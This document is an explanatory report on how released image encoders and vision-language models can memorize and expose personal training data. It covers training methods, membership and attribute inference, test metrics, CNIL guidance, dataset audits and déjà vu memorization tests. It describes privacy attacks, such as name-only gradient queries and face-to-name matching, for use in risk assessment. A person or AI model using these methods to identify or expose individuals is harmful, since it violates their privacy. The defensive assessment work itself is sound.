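# Privacy risk from memorization in released encoders and vision-language models

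## What encoders learn and how they can expose their training data

An image encoder is a machine-learning model that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar lists, so other programs can search, sort and classify pictures by comparing their embeddings. Developers train encoders on collections that range from the records of a small group of hospital patients to more than a billion photographs. Many then publish the weights, which are the model's numerical parameters, for anyone to download and run. A trained model can retain details of individual records, so someone who has the weights may be able to work out that a particular person's picture or scan was in the training set, or to recover information about it.

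The same concern applies to vision-language models, which connect images with text. Some consist of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together. Others join an image encoder to a language model and write answers to questions about images.

### What embeddings are for

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two embeddings are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A simple classifier needs little more than this measure. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) stored the embeddings of labelled pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and labelled each new picture by a vote among its nearest stored neighbours. This gave the right label for 78.3% of the new pictures, although the encoder was trained without labels.

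Other users leave the encoder unchanged and train a small model on its embeddings. *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's announcement of a family of encoders, gives the example of the World Resources Institute, which monitors forests from satellite images. In one region of Kenya, the average error in measured tree height fell from 4.1 metres with the previous encoder to 1.2 metres with a new one trained on satellite and aerial images. The same weights, and whatever training data they retain, can end up in many products this way.

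### How developers train encoders

Most of the methods below use no human labels, which is called self-supervised learning. The training program creates a task from the images themselves and adjusts the weights until the encoder does the task well.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, built the puzzle from altered copies. Their method, SimCLR, takes a batch of N images and makes two versions, or views, of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. For any one view, the other view of the same image is the right match and the remaining 2(N − 1) views in the batch are wrong ones. Training lowers the following loss for each matching pair i and j:

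loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here z is the embedding of a view, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is low when the two views of one image are more similar to each other than to anything else in the batch. With 8,192 images in a batch, each view is compared with 16,382 wrong matches. Crops of one photograph tend to share colours, so without the colour distortion a network could pair them and learn nothing about their content.

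If training only rewarded agreement between views, the encoder could score perfectly by returning the same embedding for every image, a failure called collapse. SimCLR prevents this by also comparing each view with wrong matches, which are views of other images. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) uses a loss with three terms and no wrong matches. The first term pulls the two views of an image together. The second penalizes any coordinate of the embedding that varies too little across the batch, which forces different images apart. The third penalizes coordinates that rise and fall together, since they would carry the same information.

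DINO, developed by Caron and colleagues, trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network whose weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops, typically more than half the picture, while the student also receives small ones. The student therefore has to predict the content of a whole scene from a small part of it.

The other common training task is filling in missing parts of an image. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut each image into patches, hid 75% of them and gave the encoder only the rest. A small second network, the decoder, then predicted the hidden pixels, and the loss was the squared error on the hidden patches. On unfamiliar images, the trained networks could fill the gaps with plausible but incorrect content. Recent encoders combine the two tasks. Siméoni, Vo and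 colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters both to match views and to predict the embeddings of masked patches rather than their pixels.

Captions are another source of matching pairs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP treats an image and its own caption as a match and the other captions in the batch as mismatches (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, 2024). Its image and text encoders learn to place a picture and its description close together, so a user can search or label pictures by typing words. To build a generative vision-language model, developers often train a connection between an existing image encoder and an existing language model. The image encoder may itself come from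 self-supervised training (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026).

### Backbone and projector

Methods that match views usually pass the output of the main network, the backbone, through a small extra network, the projector, and compute the loss by comparing the projector's outputs. In VICReg, the backbone produces 2,048 numbers and a three-layer projector expands them to 8,192. Bardes and colleagues intend the projector to remove whatever distinguishes the two views of an image, so that the backbone can keep that information for later tasks.

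Chen and colleagues discard the projector after training, and *Improving Pre-trained Self-Supervised Embeddings Through Effective Entropy Maximization* (2024) describes this as normal for this family of methods. Releases follow the same practice. For DINOv3, Meta announced the training code, the pre-trained backbones and some "evaluation heads", which are small add-ons for particular tasks, but did not mention projectors. Masked autoencoders have no projector, but He and colleagues likewise discard the decoder after training and keep the encoder.

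An assessor should establish early which of these parts will be released. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) found that the projector of a VICReg model usually revealed more about its training data than the backbone did, although they could still reconstruct some training images from backbone embeddings. Measuring the projector can therefore overstate the risk of a release that omits it. Some papers use "embedding" only for the projector's output and call the backbone's output a "representation", so the terms "backbone embedding" and "projector embedding" are clearer.

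### Generalization and memorization

All of these tasks reward an encoder for learning which things tend to appear together. Much of that knowledge is general. After training on thousands of pictures of lakes, an encoder associates water with ducks and pelicans, even for a lake that was not in its training data. A pattern like this, which holds across the whole data distribution, is a dataset-level correlation. It allows a reasonable guess about a picture even if the weights hold no trace of that picture.

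Memorization is the retention of something peculiar to one training record. Meehan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a black swan. They took a crop that showed only water and asked what the encoder associated with it. For the training photograph the answer was a black swan. For a photograph from outside the training set, the answer was no more specific than some kind of waterbird. Correlation could explain a correct guess only to the extent of

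p = Pr[ the object is a black swan | the crop shows water ],

for a picture drawn at random from the same distribution. If black swans were the only animals ever photographed on water, p would be close to 1 and the guess would reveal nothing about the training photograph. Ability beyond that level is what they named déjà vu memorization.

Under their working criterion, an association counts as correlation if other models, trained on similar data without a particular image, would probably make it too; otherwise it counts as memorization. The déjà vu tests apply this criterion using a reference model. The distinction matters for remedies because deleting someone's photograph from the training set does not stop a model from making a guess that the rest of the data already supports.

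### How a model that outputs only numbers can leak

A language model can print an address it has memorized, but an encoder outputs only an embedding, such as a list of 2,048 numbers. A person can learn something from these numbers only by comparing them with the embeddings of other pictures.

Meehan and colleagues took those pictures from a separate public set. They used the same encoder to embed the water crop and all the public images, then found the public images with embeddings closest to the crop's. If the nearest ones are all black swans, the crop's embedding encodes "black swan" even though the crop doesn't show one. They also trained an image generator on the public set to turn embeddings back into images.

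This kind of decoding works only if the public set contains something like the missing detail, because otherwise no neighbour can reveal it. The attacker also needs to have part of the training record already, and Meehan and colleagues concede that the exact pixels of a training image are harder to obtain than a text string that might prompt a language model. A generative vision-language model removes some of the difficulty because it already outputs text.

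### Kinds of disclosure

Privacy researchers sort leaks by what the attacker learns. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines membership inference as determining whether a particular record was in the training set. For example, an employer who has a job applicant's heart trace might discover that a cardiac clinic trained its model on that trace.

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a record recovers a sensitive detail from the rest. For example, a coworker who has someone's face, cropped from a larger photograph, might learn from the encoder that the photograph showed a political rally. Meehan and colleagues warn that models can associate a face with an activity or a place in this way.

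Identity disclosure means putting a name to an unnamed record. For example, an insurer with a customer's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, could search a hospital's anonymous embeddings for the closest match. This is realistic because the shape of each person's ECG is stable enough to serve as a biometric, as Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*.

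Reconstruction recovers a training record or a recognizable likeness of it. For example, a stranger could obtain a version of a family photograph that its owner deleted years ago. NIST also lists property inference, which infers facts about the training set as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain condition.

Membership in the training set can be harmful to reveal by itself, depending on how the developer chose the records. If a hospital trained an encoder on everyone it treated for a rare disease, knowing that a person is in the training set reveals their diagnosis. NIST uses a medical study of this kind as its example. Wang and colleagues add that membership can reveal which institution a person visited or which study they joined. For such data they define membership by person, because each patient contributes many overlapping segments of one recording and identifying any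 of them as training data causes the harm.

Learning that a photograph was in a web crawl usually reveals very little about the person in it. Siméoni and colleagues, for example, drew on about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and selected 1,689 million of them for one part of their training data. Finding a photograph among them mostly shows that it was once public, though this can matter if someone posted it by mistake and soon took it down. NIST also notes that attackers can use membership inference as a building block for extracting data, so other kinds of disclosure remain possible even when membership itself is harmless.

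### How to score a test

A membership test scores each record and flags those above a threshold as members. The counts below are invented for a trial on 100 members and 1,000 non-members.

| Score | Members | Non-members |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 40 | 10 |
| Middle | 30 | 190 |
| Low | 30 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

If the tester flags only the high scores, the true-positive rate, also called recall, is 40/100, or 40%, and the false-positive rate is 10/1,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are members, here 40/50, or 80%. Flagging the middle scores as well raises recall to 70%, but it also raises the false-positive rate to 20% and lowers precision to 70/270, about 26%.

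Precision also depends on the proportion of members in the trial, so a precision figure means little without it. Suppose the same 100 members are mixed with a million outsiders. The strict threshold still identifies 40 members, but it also wrongly flags 10,000 outsiders, and precision falls to 0.4%.

AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, summarizes a test's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting half. In the table, the member scores higher in 63,600 of the 100,000 possible pairs and ties in 30,100, so the AUC is about 0.79. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

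A single average such as the AUC can hide the cases that matter most. Wang and colleagues tested several encoders trained on one set of heart recordings, setting each threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%. One encoder had an AUC of 0.647 and a true-positive rate of zero, while another had a lower AUC of 0.606 and a true-positive rate of 32%. The non-members came from other heart datasets, so differences in equipment may have influenced both results, but the example shows why an assessor should report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate alongside the AUC.

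### Differential privacy

These metrics describe one test, and a better test may exist. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds for every test. A training procedure M satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one training record barely changes how likely training is to produce any given model. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can catch at most about 2.7% of members, compared with 40% in the table. Developers obtain the guarantee by changing how they train the model, which usually reduces accuracy. The guarantee applies to one record at a time, so a patient who contributed a hundred recordings gets far weaker protection unless the developer treats all hundred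 as a single record.

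## Deciding which disclosure to test for

Without a guarantee such as differential privacy, an assessor has to rely on tests, and each test covers only one kind of disclosure. The first step is therefore to write down who might learn what about whom, for example, "An insurer with an applicant's chest scan could learn that the applicant attends an HIV clinic." A statement such as "The model might leak patient data" is too vague to test because it leaves out both the outsider and the information at stake.

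Each entry should also include what access the outsider has to the model and what they already know. These facts determine which attacks are possible and whether a successful attack would reveal anything new. If the insurer already got the scan from the clinic, extracting it from the model would reveal nothing new.

### Levels of access

Access is narrowest when a service keeps the weights private. Wang and colleagues describe three such cases for heart-signal encoders. An outsider may see only a single score for a recording, such as a measure of signal quality, may query many segments of one person's recording and combine the scores, or may receive the embeddings themselves. Hiding the embeddings doesn't always help. For one encoder trained on a small cohort, an attack on the scores identified 63% of members, while an attack on the embeddings identified only 14%.

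Someone with the backbone weights can compute embeddings for any image on their own computer and read the output of every internal layer. The projector, if it is also released, often reveals more about the training data. A text encoder lets an outsider use names and descriptions as queries.

A service also gives its operator some control. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, lists several protections in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), including restricted access, altered outputs and logs of every use. These protections don't restrict someone who has downloaded the weights. That person can run unlimited, unlogged queries, and developers generally have no central way to monitor them, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Someone with the weights can also compute gradients, which show how a small change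 to an input image would change its embedding.

A developer also cannot recall the copies, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes about open weights in general. An attack invented next year will work on every copy downloaded today. Keeping a model private lowers the risk but does not remove it, and CNIL expects an assessment to consider people who gain access without permission.

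### What the outsider already has

The table matches the outsider's starting point to what they might learn.

| Outsider has | Outsider might learn | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The exact image | Whether it was in the training set | Scores or embeddings |
| Part of the image | What the rest showed | Embeddings, plus a set of public images |
| Photographs of a person and a list of names | Which name belongs to the person | Queries to an image and a text encoder |
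| Only a name | Whether the training set had a picture with that name | Weights of both encoders |
| Only a topic | Whether the training set covered that topic | Depends on the method |

Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) developed the name-only attack in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* for auditors who may not handle people's photographs. The attack starts from random noise and uses gradients to bring its image embedding as close as possible to the text embedding of the name, then repeats this from several random starts. For a name that appeared in training, the final embeddings should match the name more closely and vary less from run to run. The attack flags names whose results stand out from those for gibberish strings. A real name might stand out from gibberish even if it was never in the training data, so a fair trial also needs real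 names from outside that data.

An assessor can leave out attacks that nobody is likely to attempt. CNIL judges this likelihood by the extra information an attacker would need, the cost and time of getting it, and the techniques that exist or are in development. Photographs and names are easy to find on social media. The exact file of someone's hospital scan is much harder to get, although an insurer or another hospital may have it.

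### Signs that a model needs attack testing

CNIL lists nine indicators that a model may have retained personal data and needs attack testing. Three concern the training data:

- **Identifying data**, such as names, faces, voices, addresses or exact dates of birth.
- **Rare records**, which differ from most of the training set and which models tend to memorize first.
- **Duplicates**, exact or approximate, which models also tend to memorize first.

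Four concern the model and how the developer trained it:

- **Many parameters** relative to the amount of training data.
- **Overfitting**, which means that the model follows its training data too closely.
- **No formal privacy guarantee**, such as differential privacy.
- **Fine-tuning on personal data**, which means training an existing model further on a new set of records.

The remaining two are functions that produce data similar to the training data, such as text or image generation, and successful attacks on similar models.

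CNIL sets no cut-off for the number of parameters because the risk depends on the context. The largest DINOv3 encoder has no more than about four parameters per training image. A hypothetical encoder with 25 million parameters and 20,000 training scans would have 1,250 parameters per scan. Most self-supervised image encoders meet the indicator for known attacks, since *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (2025) reviews successful membership attacks on encoders that match views and on encoders that fill in masked patches.

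One indicator can be enough to justify testing. CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer risk from patients' locations, medical histories and habits. Some areas have few patients in the training data, and an attacker might use the model's scores to work out whether one of those patients has cancer. CNIL considers these rare records sufficient reason to test.

CNIL warns, however, that a model with none of these indicators may still have memorized personal data and may still need an attack test.

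### Which attacks to try first

CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attack and moving on to harder ones. For an encoder, the assessor might first compare the embeddings of several crops of one image, and later train imitation models or an image generator. Resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another.

When an attack succeeds, the assessor identifies what type of data it recovered. They can then stop and assume that an attacker could extract every other type of training data just as easily, or continue testing to find out how likely extraction is for each type.

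CNIL illustrates this with a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports, after replacing the patients' names with codes. Simple queries recover some of the public text. If the hospital stops there, it must treat the medical reports as equally exposed. Harder attacks might show that the reports are better protected, which would affect the safeguards the hospital needs under data protection law. A hospital that fine-tunes a web-trained image encoder on its own scans must also decide whether to run harder attacks.

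Published attacks are often difficult to reuse. In *PANAME* (2025), CNIL attributes this to a scattered literature, research code that needs much more development, and the lack of a standard way to write privacy tests. CNIL and three partners began an 18-month project to build a shared software library, and CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited organisations to try it. CNIL's checklist *Development of AI Systems* also advises developers to reassess their models regularly. It covers whether attacks are needed, how deep they should go, and how likely extraction is for each type of data.

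### Personal data in web-scale image sets

Audits can show what kinds of personal data are in web image sets too large to check in full. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2022. They used software to flag likely personal information in a random 0.1% of the set, then checked flagged items by hand. They found passports, driving licences, US social security numbers, and credit cards with names and security codes. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition.

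They also counted résumés. A keyword search produced 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed legible documents that were not obviously fake. They matched 168 of these to people with a public online presence, such as a LinkedIn profile, requiring at least three details to agree. Scaling this up, they estimated that the full set contains at least 136,000 résumés. The true number is probably higher because the keyword search misses some résumés and not everyone has a public profile.

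CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default. To test how well this works, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images. The second detector flagged faces in 1,445 images where the original had found none, and 854 of those images showed real people. They estimate that at least 100 million images in the full set contain faces the program leaves unblurred. Most of these faces are small, but 52 of the 854 images had a name in the picture or caption.

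By April 2025, 21.4% of the sampled image links no longer worked. A model trained on an earlier download may therefore retain details of pictures that are no longer on the web.

In *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026), Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-text pairs, for pregnancy ultrasounds. Their classifier flagged 1,364 images. Copy-detection software removed 319 as duplicates, and a manual check left 833. Text-recognition software found a name, place, date or phone number in 191 of the remaining images. That count is rough because, in a sample of 200 images they checked by hand, the software missed about two-thirds of the names, and 38% of the names it reported were wrong.

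These ultrasounds are rare, often duplicated and sometimes identifying, so they meet three of CNIL's indicators. As Hong and colleagues acknowledge, a model won't necessarily leak the personal data in its training set. But an assessor can use an audit to decide which records to test first.

### Example: a CLIP-type model trained on web data

If a developer publishes the image and text encoders of a model trained on a set like CommonPool, a learned link between faces and names could do more harm than revealing that a single photograph was in the training set. A stranger could compare pictures from someone's anonymous account with a list of likely names and identify the person.

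Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, developed a suitable test for whether a person was in the training data. They took up to 30 photographs of the person and 1,000 names, including the correct one, and put each name into 21 phrases such as "a photo of [name]". For each phrase, they matched each photograph to the name with the closest text embedding, then chose the name matched most often. If this was the correct name for at least one phrase, they concluded that the person was in the training data.

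In a controlled experiment, researchers added 75 captioned pictures of each of 100 celebrities to a training set of 2.8 million image-caption pairs and left out 100 other celebrities. The test identified more than 95% of the added celebrities and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the others. It identified about two-thirds of the added celebrities when each had ten training pictures, and about a quarter when each had one.

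They also tested models trained on LAION-400M and had no false positives, but they had found only eight celebrities who were missing from that dataset. With so few non-members, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 31% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

The developer's own test should include people who appear only a few times in the training data, since most private individuals will be in that position. It also needs a comparison group of similar age, sex and ethnicity, because the encoders may favour a plausible name for a face that was never in the training data. The developer could then test this claim:

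*Given 30 photographs and 1,000 candidate names, the two encoders pick out the correct name at most two percentage points more often for people who appear with their names in one to ten training images than for similar people outside the training set.*

### Example: an encoder trained on one hospital's scans

Suppose a hospital trains an encoder on chest scans from the patients of its HIV clinic and plans to publish only the backbone. An outsider who found out that a person's scan was in the training set would learn that person's HIV status, which the scan itself may not show. The outsider could be an insurer that received the scan from an applicant without being told where it came from.

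Several of CNIL's indicators apply. The training set is small, repeat scans of one patient are near-duplicates, and scans of unusual anatomy are rare records. In a related field, Wang and colleagues found that heart-signal encoders leaked the most when the cohort was small or came from one institution.

The insurer has an exact scan and the backbone weights, so the hospital should start with a membership test on the backbone. The insurer has no text encoder, so it can't query the model with the applicant's name. Someone with a different scan of the same patient would face a harder task, so that case needs a separate claim.

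To keep differences between scanners from influencing the result, the hospital should take its non-members from the same clinic, by setting aside some patients before training begins. It could then test this claim:

*At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the clinic patients left out of training, someone with the backbone weights and one training scan from each member can correctly flag no more than 2% of the members.*

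## Measuring memorization by training two models

The HIV clinic could use a membership test to learn whether an insurer would be able to recognize a training scan, but not whether someone with part of a scan could recover a detail of the rest. To measure this second kind of disclosure, called attribute inference, a developer who holds the training set can train a target model on data that includes the record and a reference model on data that excludes it, then compare them. If both models lead to the same guess about the missing detail, a dataset-level correlation probably explains it, but if only the target model does, memorization is the likely explanation.

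Training a new reference model for every record would take far too much compute. Meehan and colleagues avoided this by dividing their test pictures between two training sets and training one model on each. Each test picture is then missing from one model's training set, so two models are enough to test all the pictures.

### The test for images

They used a face-blurred copy of ImageNet, in which some pictures have boxes around the labelled objects. The test has seven steps:

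1. Divide the pictures into three sets, A, B and X, with no picture in more than one set. A and B should be samples of the same kind of data.
2. Train the target model on A and the reference model on B, using the same architecture and settings.
3. Take a picture from A and cut out the largest rectangle of background that touches none of the boxes.
4. Embed this crop and every picture in X with the target model, then find the 100 pictures in X whose embeddings are closest to the crop's.
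5. Take the most common label among those 100 pictures as the guess about the missing object.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the reference model, using the same crop and the same set X.
7. Check both guesses against the true label, then move on to the next picture in A.

The reference model needs its own embeddings of X because two separately trained models map the same picture to different embeddings, so distances are only meaningful between embeddings from the same model.

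The crop of the black swan photograph shows only water. If most of the target model's 100 neighbours for that crop are black swans, the guess is "black swan". If the reference model's neighbours are also black swans, something about the water must be typical of black swan pictures. If they are a mixture of ducks, pelicans and otters, the target model has probably memorized the photograph.

Two pictures of dams show both results. In one, the background crop included a type of concrete structure common in pictures of dams, and both models returned dams. In the other, the crop contained only water. The reference model's neighbours were things commonly found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines, while the target model's neighbours were all dams.

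The neighbours can also reveal details that the labels leave out. ImageNet has a single category for badgers, but the target model's neighbours for two training pictures of European badgers were all European badgers. Its neighbours for two pictures of American badgers were American badgers. Meehan and colleagues picked these examples by hand from the most confident results, so they show that such leaks happen but not how often.

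### Setting up a fair comparison

For their main experiments, Meehan and colleagues trained each model on 300,000 pictures and searched a set X of 500,000. Too few pictures had boxes to fill both training sets, so they added pictures without boxes, some of which ended up in both. This did not affect the comparison because they tested only pictures unique to one set. They also skipped pictures whose background crop was smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, since a crop that small does not give a meaningful embedding.

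They then swapped the roles of the two models, testing the pictures in B with the model trained on B as the target, and averaged the two results. Swapping takes very little extra work because both models already exist, and it reduces the influence of an uneven split. The number of neighbours made little difference as long as it was above 50 and below 300, which is the number of pictures per category in each training set.

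For the many collections without bounding boxes, Meehan and colleagues suggest using the lower left corner of each picture as the background crop, since the main object is usually near the centre. This version reproduced the main trends but slightly underestimated memorization, because some corners include part of the object, which allows the reference model to identify it too.

Developers should test the part of the model they plan to release. Meehan and colleagues took their main results from the projector. For VICReg, the gap between the two models almost disappeared when they used the backbone instead. For SimCLR, which has a smaller projector, the backbone showed about as much memorization as the projector, so removing the projector does not always solve the problem.

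Testers can adapt the test to other details by changing what they hide and what they look up. For example, a hospital could hide the part of a chest scan that shows a pacemaker and check whether the nearest scans in X come from patients with pacemakers. It should assign all of a patient's scans to either A or B. Otherwise the reference model could learn about a patient from another of their scans, and the test would understate memorization.

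### Confidence and the déjà vu score

Some guesses are more reliable than others, and an outsider can estimate which ones without knowing the answers. If nearly all of the 100 neighbours have the same label, the guess is more likely to be right than if they have dozens of different labels. Meehan and colleagues measure this agreement as

confidence = Σ_c q_c log q_c,

where q_c is the share of neighbours with label c. Confidence is 0, its highest value, when all 100 neighbours agree. It falls to about −0.69 when they are split evenly between two labels, and further as they spread over more.

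Ranking the training pictures by confidence puts those that are probably the most memorized at the top. Guesses from a VICReg model were right nearly 95% of the time for the 1% of pictures with the highest confidence. An outsider could use the same ranking to decide which guesses to trust, since computing it requires only the target model.

The 95% figure describes the success of the guesses, and some of that success comes from correlation. A crop that shows a basketball player gives away the missing ball, even with a model that was not trained on the picture. Guesses from the reference model were also right far more often than the one in a thousand expected from picking a category at random. To remove this part, Meehan and colleagues define the déjà vu score at p% as

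accuracy of the target model on its p% most confident guesses − accuracy of the reference model on its p% most confident guesses.

Both models make predictions about pictures in A, but each model's predictions are ranked by its own confidence. In the published results at p = 20, VICReg scored 33.2 percentage points and a conventional classifier trained with labels scored 8.9. The difference is striking because the classifier was trained to link random crops to the label of the whole picture, whereas VICReg received no labels.

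Meehan and colleagues chose 20% because the gap for VICReg was close to its largest there. The score is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much of a training set is at risk. It may also compare the models on different pictures, since each model has its own most confident 20%.

### The four outcomes

The tester estimates how many pictures are at risk by looking at the two guesses for each picture in A. Each pair of guesses has four possible outcomes, shown here with invented counts for 1,000 pictures.

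| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Target model right | 120 correlated | 160 memorized | 280 |
| Target model wrong | 45 misrepresented | 675 unassociated | 720 |
| Total | 165 | 835 | 1,000 |

"Misrepresented" pictures are the surprising ones, because only the model that was not trained on the picture gave the right label. Meehan and colleagues attribute these to chance. But if the reference model can be right by luck when the target model is wrong, the reverse must happen too, so some of the 160 pictures in the "memorized" group are also there by luck. If luck favours both models equally, about 45 of them are. This leaves

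160 − 45 = 115 pictures, or 11.5% of the total.

Subtracting the reference model's total from the target model's gives the same number (280 − 165). The estimate is therefore the two models' difference in accuracy over all pictures, without selecting pictures by confidence.

In the real experiment, VICReg went through its training set 1,000 times. More than 15% of pictures were then in the memorized group, and fewer than 5% were misrepresented. Meehan and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized at least 10% of its training set.

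The subtraction assumes the two models are equally good at guessing from correlation. Suppose the developer in the invented example stopped training the reference model too early, so it missed 30 of the 120 correlated pictures. The developer would then count those 30 as memorized, and the estimate would rise from 115 to 145 even though the target model had not changed. Before trusting the result, a developer should check that the two models perform about equally well on pictures that neither was trained on.

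Other errors make the estimate too low. A picture that the target model has memorized counts as correlated if its label is also easy to guess from the background. The test also checks only the label, so it misses cases where the model retained the colour of a car but not that it was a car.

The subtraction also doesn't identify which 45 of the 160 pictures were lucky guesses. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) compared reference models trained with VICReg, DINO and a similar method called Barlow Twins, and found that the models agreed on only about 40% of the pictures whose labels they guessed correctly. A picture can therefore count as memorized with one reference model and correlated with another. A developer who needs to identify the exposed individuals could train several reference models and look for pictures that only the target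 model gets right.

### What counts as memorized

Kokhlikyan and colleagues distinguish two definitions of memorization. Let v be the known part of a record, such as the background, and t the missing part, such as the label. Under the déjà vu definition, model f has memorized the record if some method h can recover t from the model and v, although t is not the most likely value given v alone:

h(f, v) = t, but argmax over t′ of Pr(t′ | v) ≠ t.

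Under the other definition, adapted from earlier work on classifiers, the model has memorized the record if the guess is right when the record is in the training set and wrong after retraining without it. Checking this directly would take training one extra model per record.

The two definitions can disagree about a particular record, and the two-model test doesn't match either of them exactly. The reference model lacks all the test pictures in A, not just the one being tested. Suppose A contains two nearly identical photographs from the same family album. Deleting one would leave the other in the training set, so the retrained model might still give the right answer, and the second definition would not count the photograph as memorized. The two-model test would count it, because the reference model was trained on neither. This result is usually more useful for a privacy assessment, because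 the family is exposed either way.

### Why a common check for overfitting missed the effect

Developers often judge an encoder by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on its embeddings. They can compare the probe's accuracy on the training pictures with its accuracy on new ones. A large gap suggests overfitting and might also be a sign of memorization.

Meehan and colleagues found that the probe's train-test gap did not track the déjà vu score. As they extended VICReg's training from 250 to 1,000 passes through the data, the déjà vu score rose from under 10 to over 30 percentage points, while the probe's gap changed by only a few points. When they enlarged the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures, the probe's gap shrank by more than half, which would normally be reassuring, but the déjà vu score stayed roughly the same.

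A likely reason is that the probe uses the whole picture. When the black swan is visible, a good encoder can represent it equally well in a training photograph and in a new one, so remembering the training photograph gives little advantage. In the déjà vu test, the swan is outside the crop, and the model's memory of the photograph can determine whether the guess is right. A developer who relies on the probe to check for overfitting, one of CNIL's indicators, could therefore conclude that a model is safe when it has memorized a substantial part of its training data.

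### The test for image-caption pairs

The background test suits pictures with one main object. Photographs from the web often show many objects, and a CLIP-type model also learns from captions. *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) adapted the test by using the caption as the known part of the record and the objects in the picture as the missing part.

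Captions rarely list everything in a picture. Training brings a caption's embedding close to its image's embedding, so the caption's embedding may reflect objects that the caption doesn't mention.

The developer again trains a target model on set A and a reference model on set B, this time on image-caption pairs. They embed a caption from A with the target model's text encoder, embed a separate set of public images with its image encoder, and retrieve the images closest to the caption. An object detector lists the objects in those images, and the developer compares the list with the objects in the image originally paired with the caption. The developer then repeats this with the reference model.

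Jayaraman and colleagues illustrate this with a training picture captioned "Healthy Fruits Have Vitamin D". It contained 44 different objects, including oranges, bananas, carrots and lettuce. The images retrieved with the target model contained 39 of them, compared with only 10 for the reference model. Some fruit is easy to predict from the caption, so the evidence of memorization is the difference between 39 and 10.

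They describe such results with two measures. Recall is the share of the picture's objects that appear in the retrieved images, and precision is the share of objects in the retrieved images that are also in the picture:

recall = objects in both / objects in the original picture

precision = objects in both / objects in the retrieved images

In the example, the target model had a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.53, compared with 0.23 and 0.21 for the reference model. A precision of 0.53 means almost half of the objects in the retrieved images were not in the original picture. An outsider would have a long list of possible objects without knowing which were correct.

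### Population precision and recall gaps

To summarize a whole training set, Jayaraman and colleagues count how often each model does better. The population recall gap is

PRG = (number of records where the target model has higher recall − number where the reference model does) / number of records in A.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 records, the target model has higher recall for 400, the reference model has higher recall for 350, and they tie for the other 250. The recall gap is then (400 − 350)/1,000, or 0.05. If neither model had memorized anything, each should have higher recall about equally often, so the gap should be close to zero. The population precision gap (PPG) is calculated the same way, using precision instead of recall.

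As with the subtraction of misrepresented pictures, records that the target model has not memorized should cancel out on average, and each memorized record can add at most one to the difference. So a gap of 0.05 suggests that memorization affected at least 5% of the records, if the two models are otherwise equally good. The gap doesn't measure how much each record revealed, because recovering one extra object counts the same as recovering thirty.

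Jayaraman and colleagues trained pairs of models on up to 50 million image-caption pairs from a filtered version of the LAION web collection. They searched two public sets, ImageNet (1.28 million images) and a separate set of 50 million LAION images.

| Training pairs | PPG, ImageNet search | PRG, ImageNet search | PPG, LAION search | PRG, LAION search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 0.158 | 0.167 | 0.268 | 0.275 |
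| 10 million | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.159 | 0.152 |
| 50 million | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.057 |

The gaps shrank as the training set grew, but they did not disappear, and the number of affected records may have increased. With the LAION search, a recall gap of 0.275 on one million pairs corresponds to about 275,000 records, and a gap of 0.057 on 50 million pairs corresponds to about 2.85 million.

Using LAION instead of ImageNet as the public set also raised every gap by more than half, although the models were the same. A larger and more varied collection is more likely to contain images that resemble the missing scene. A developer should therefore search the largest relevant collection that an outsider could realistically obtain, and report which one they used.

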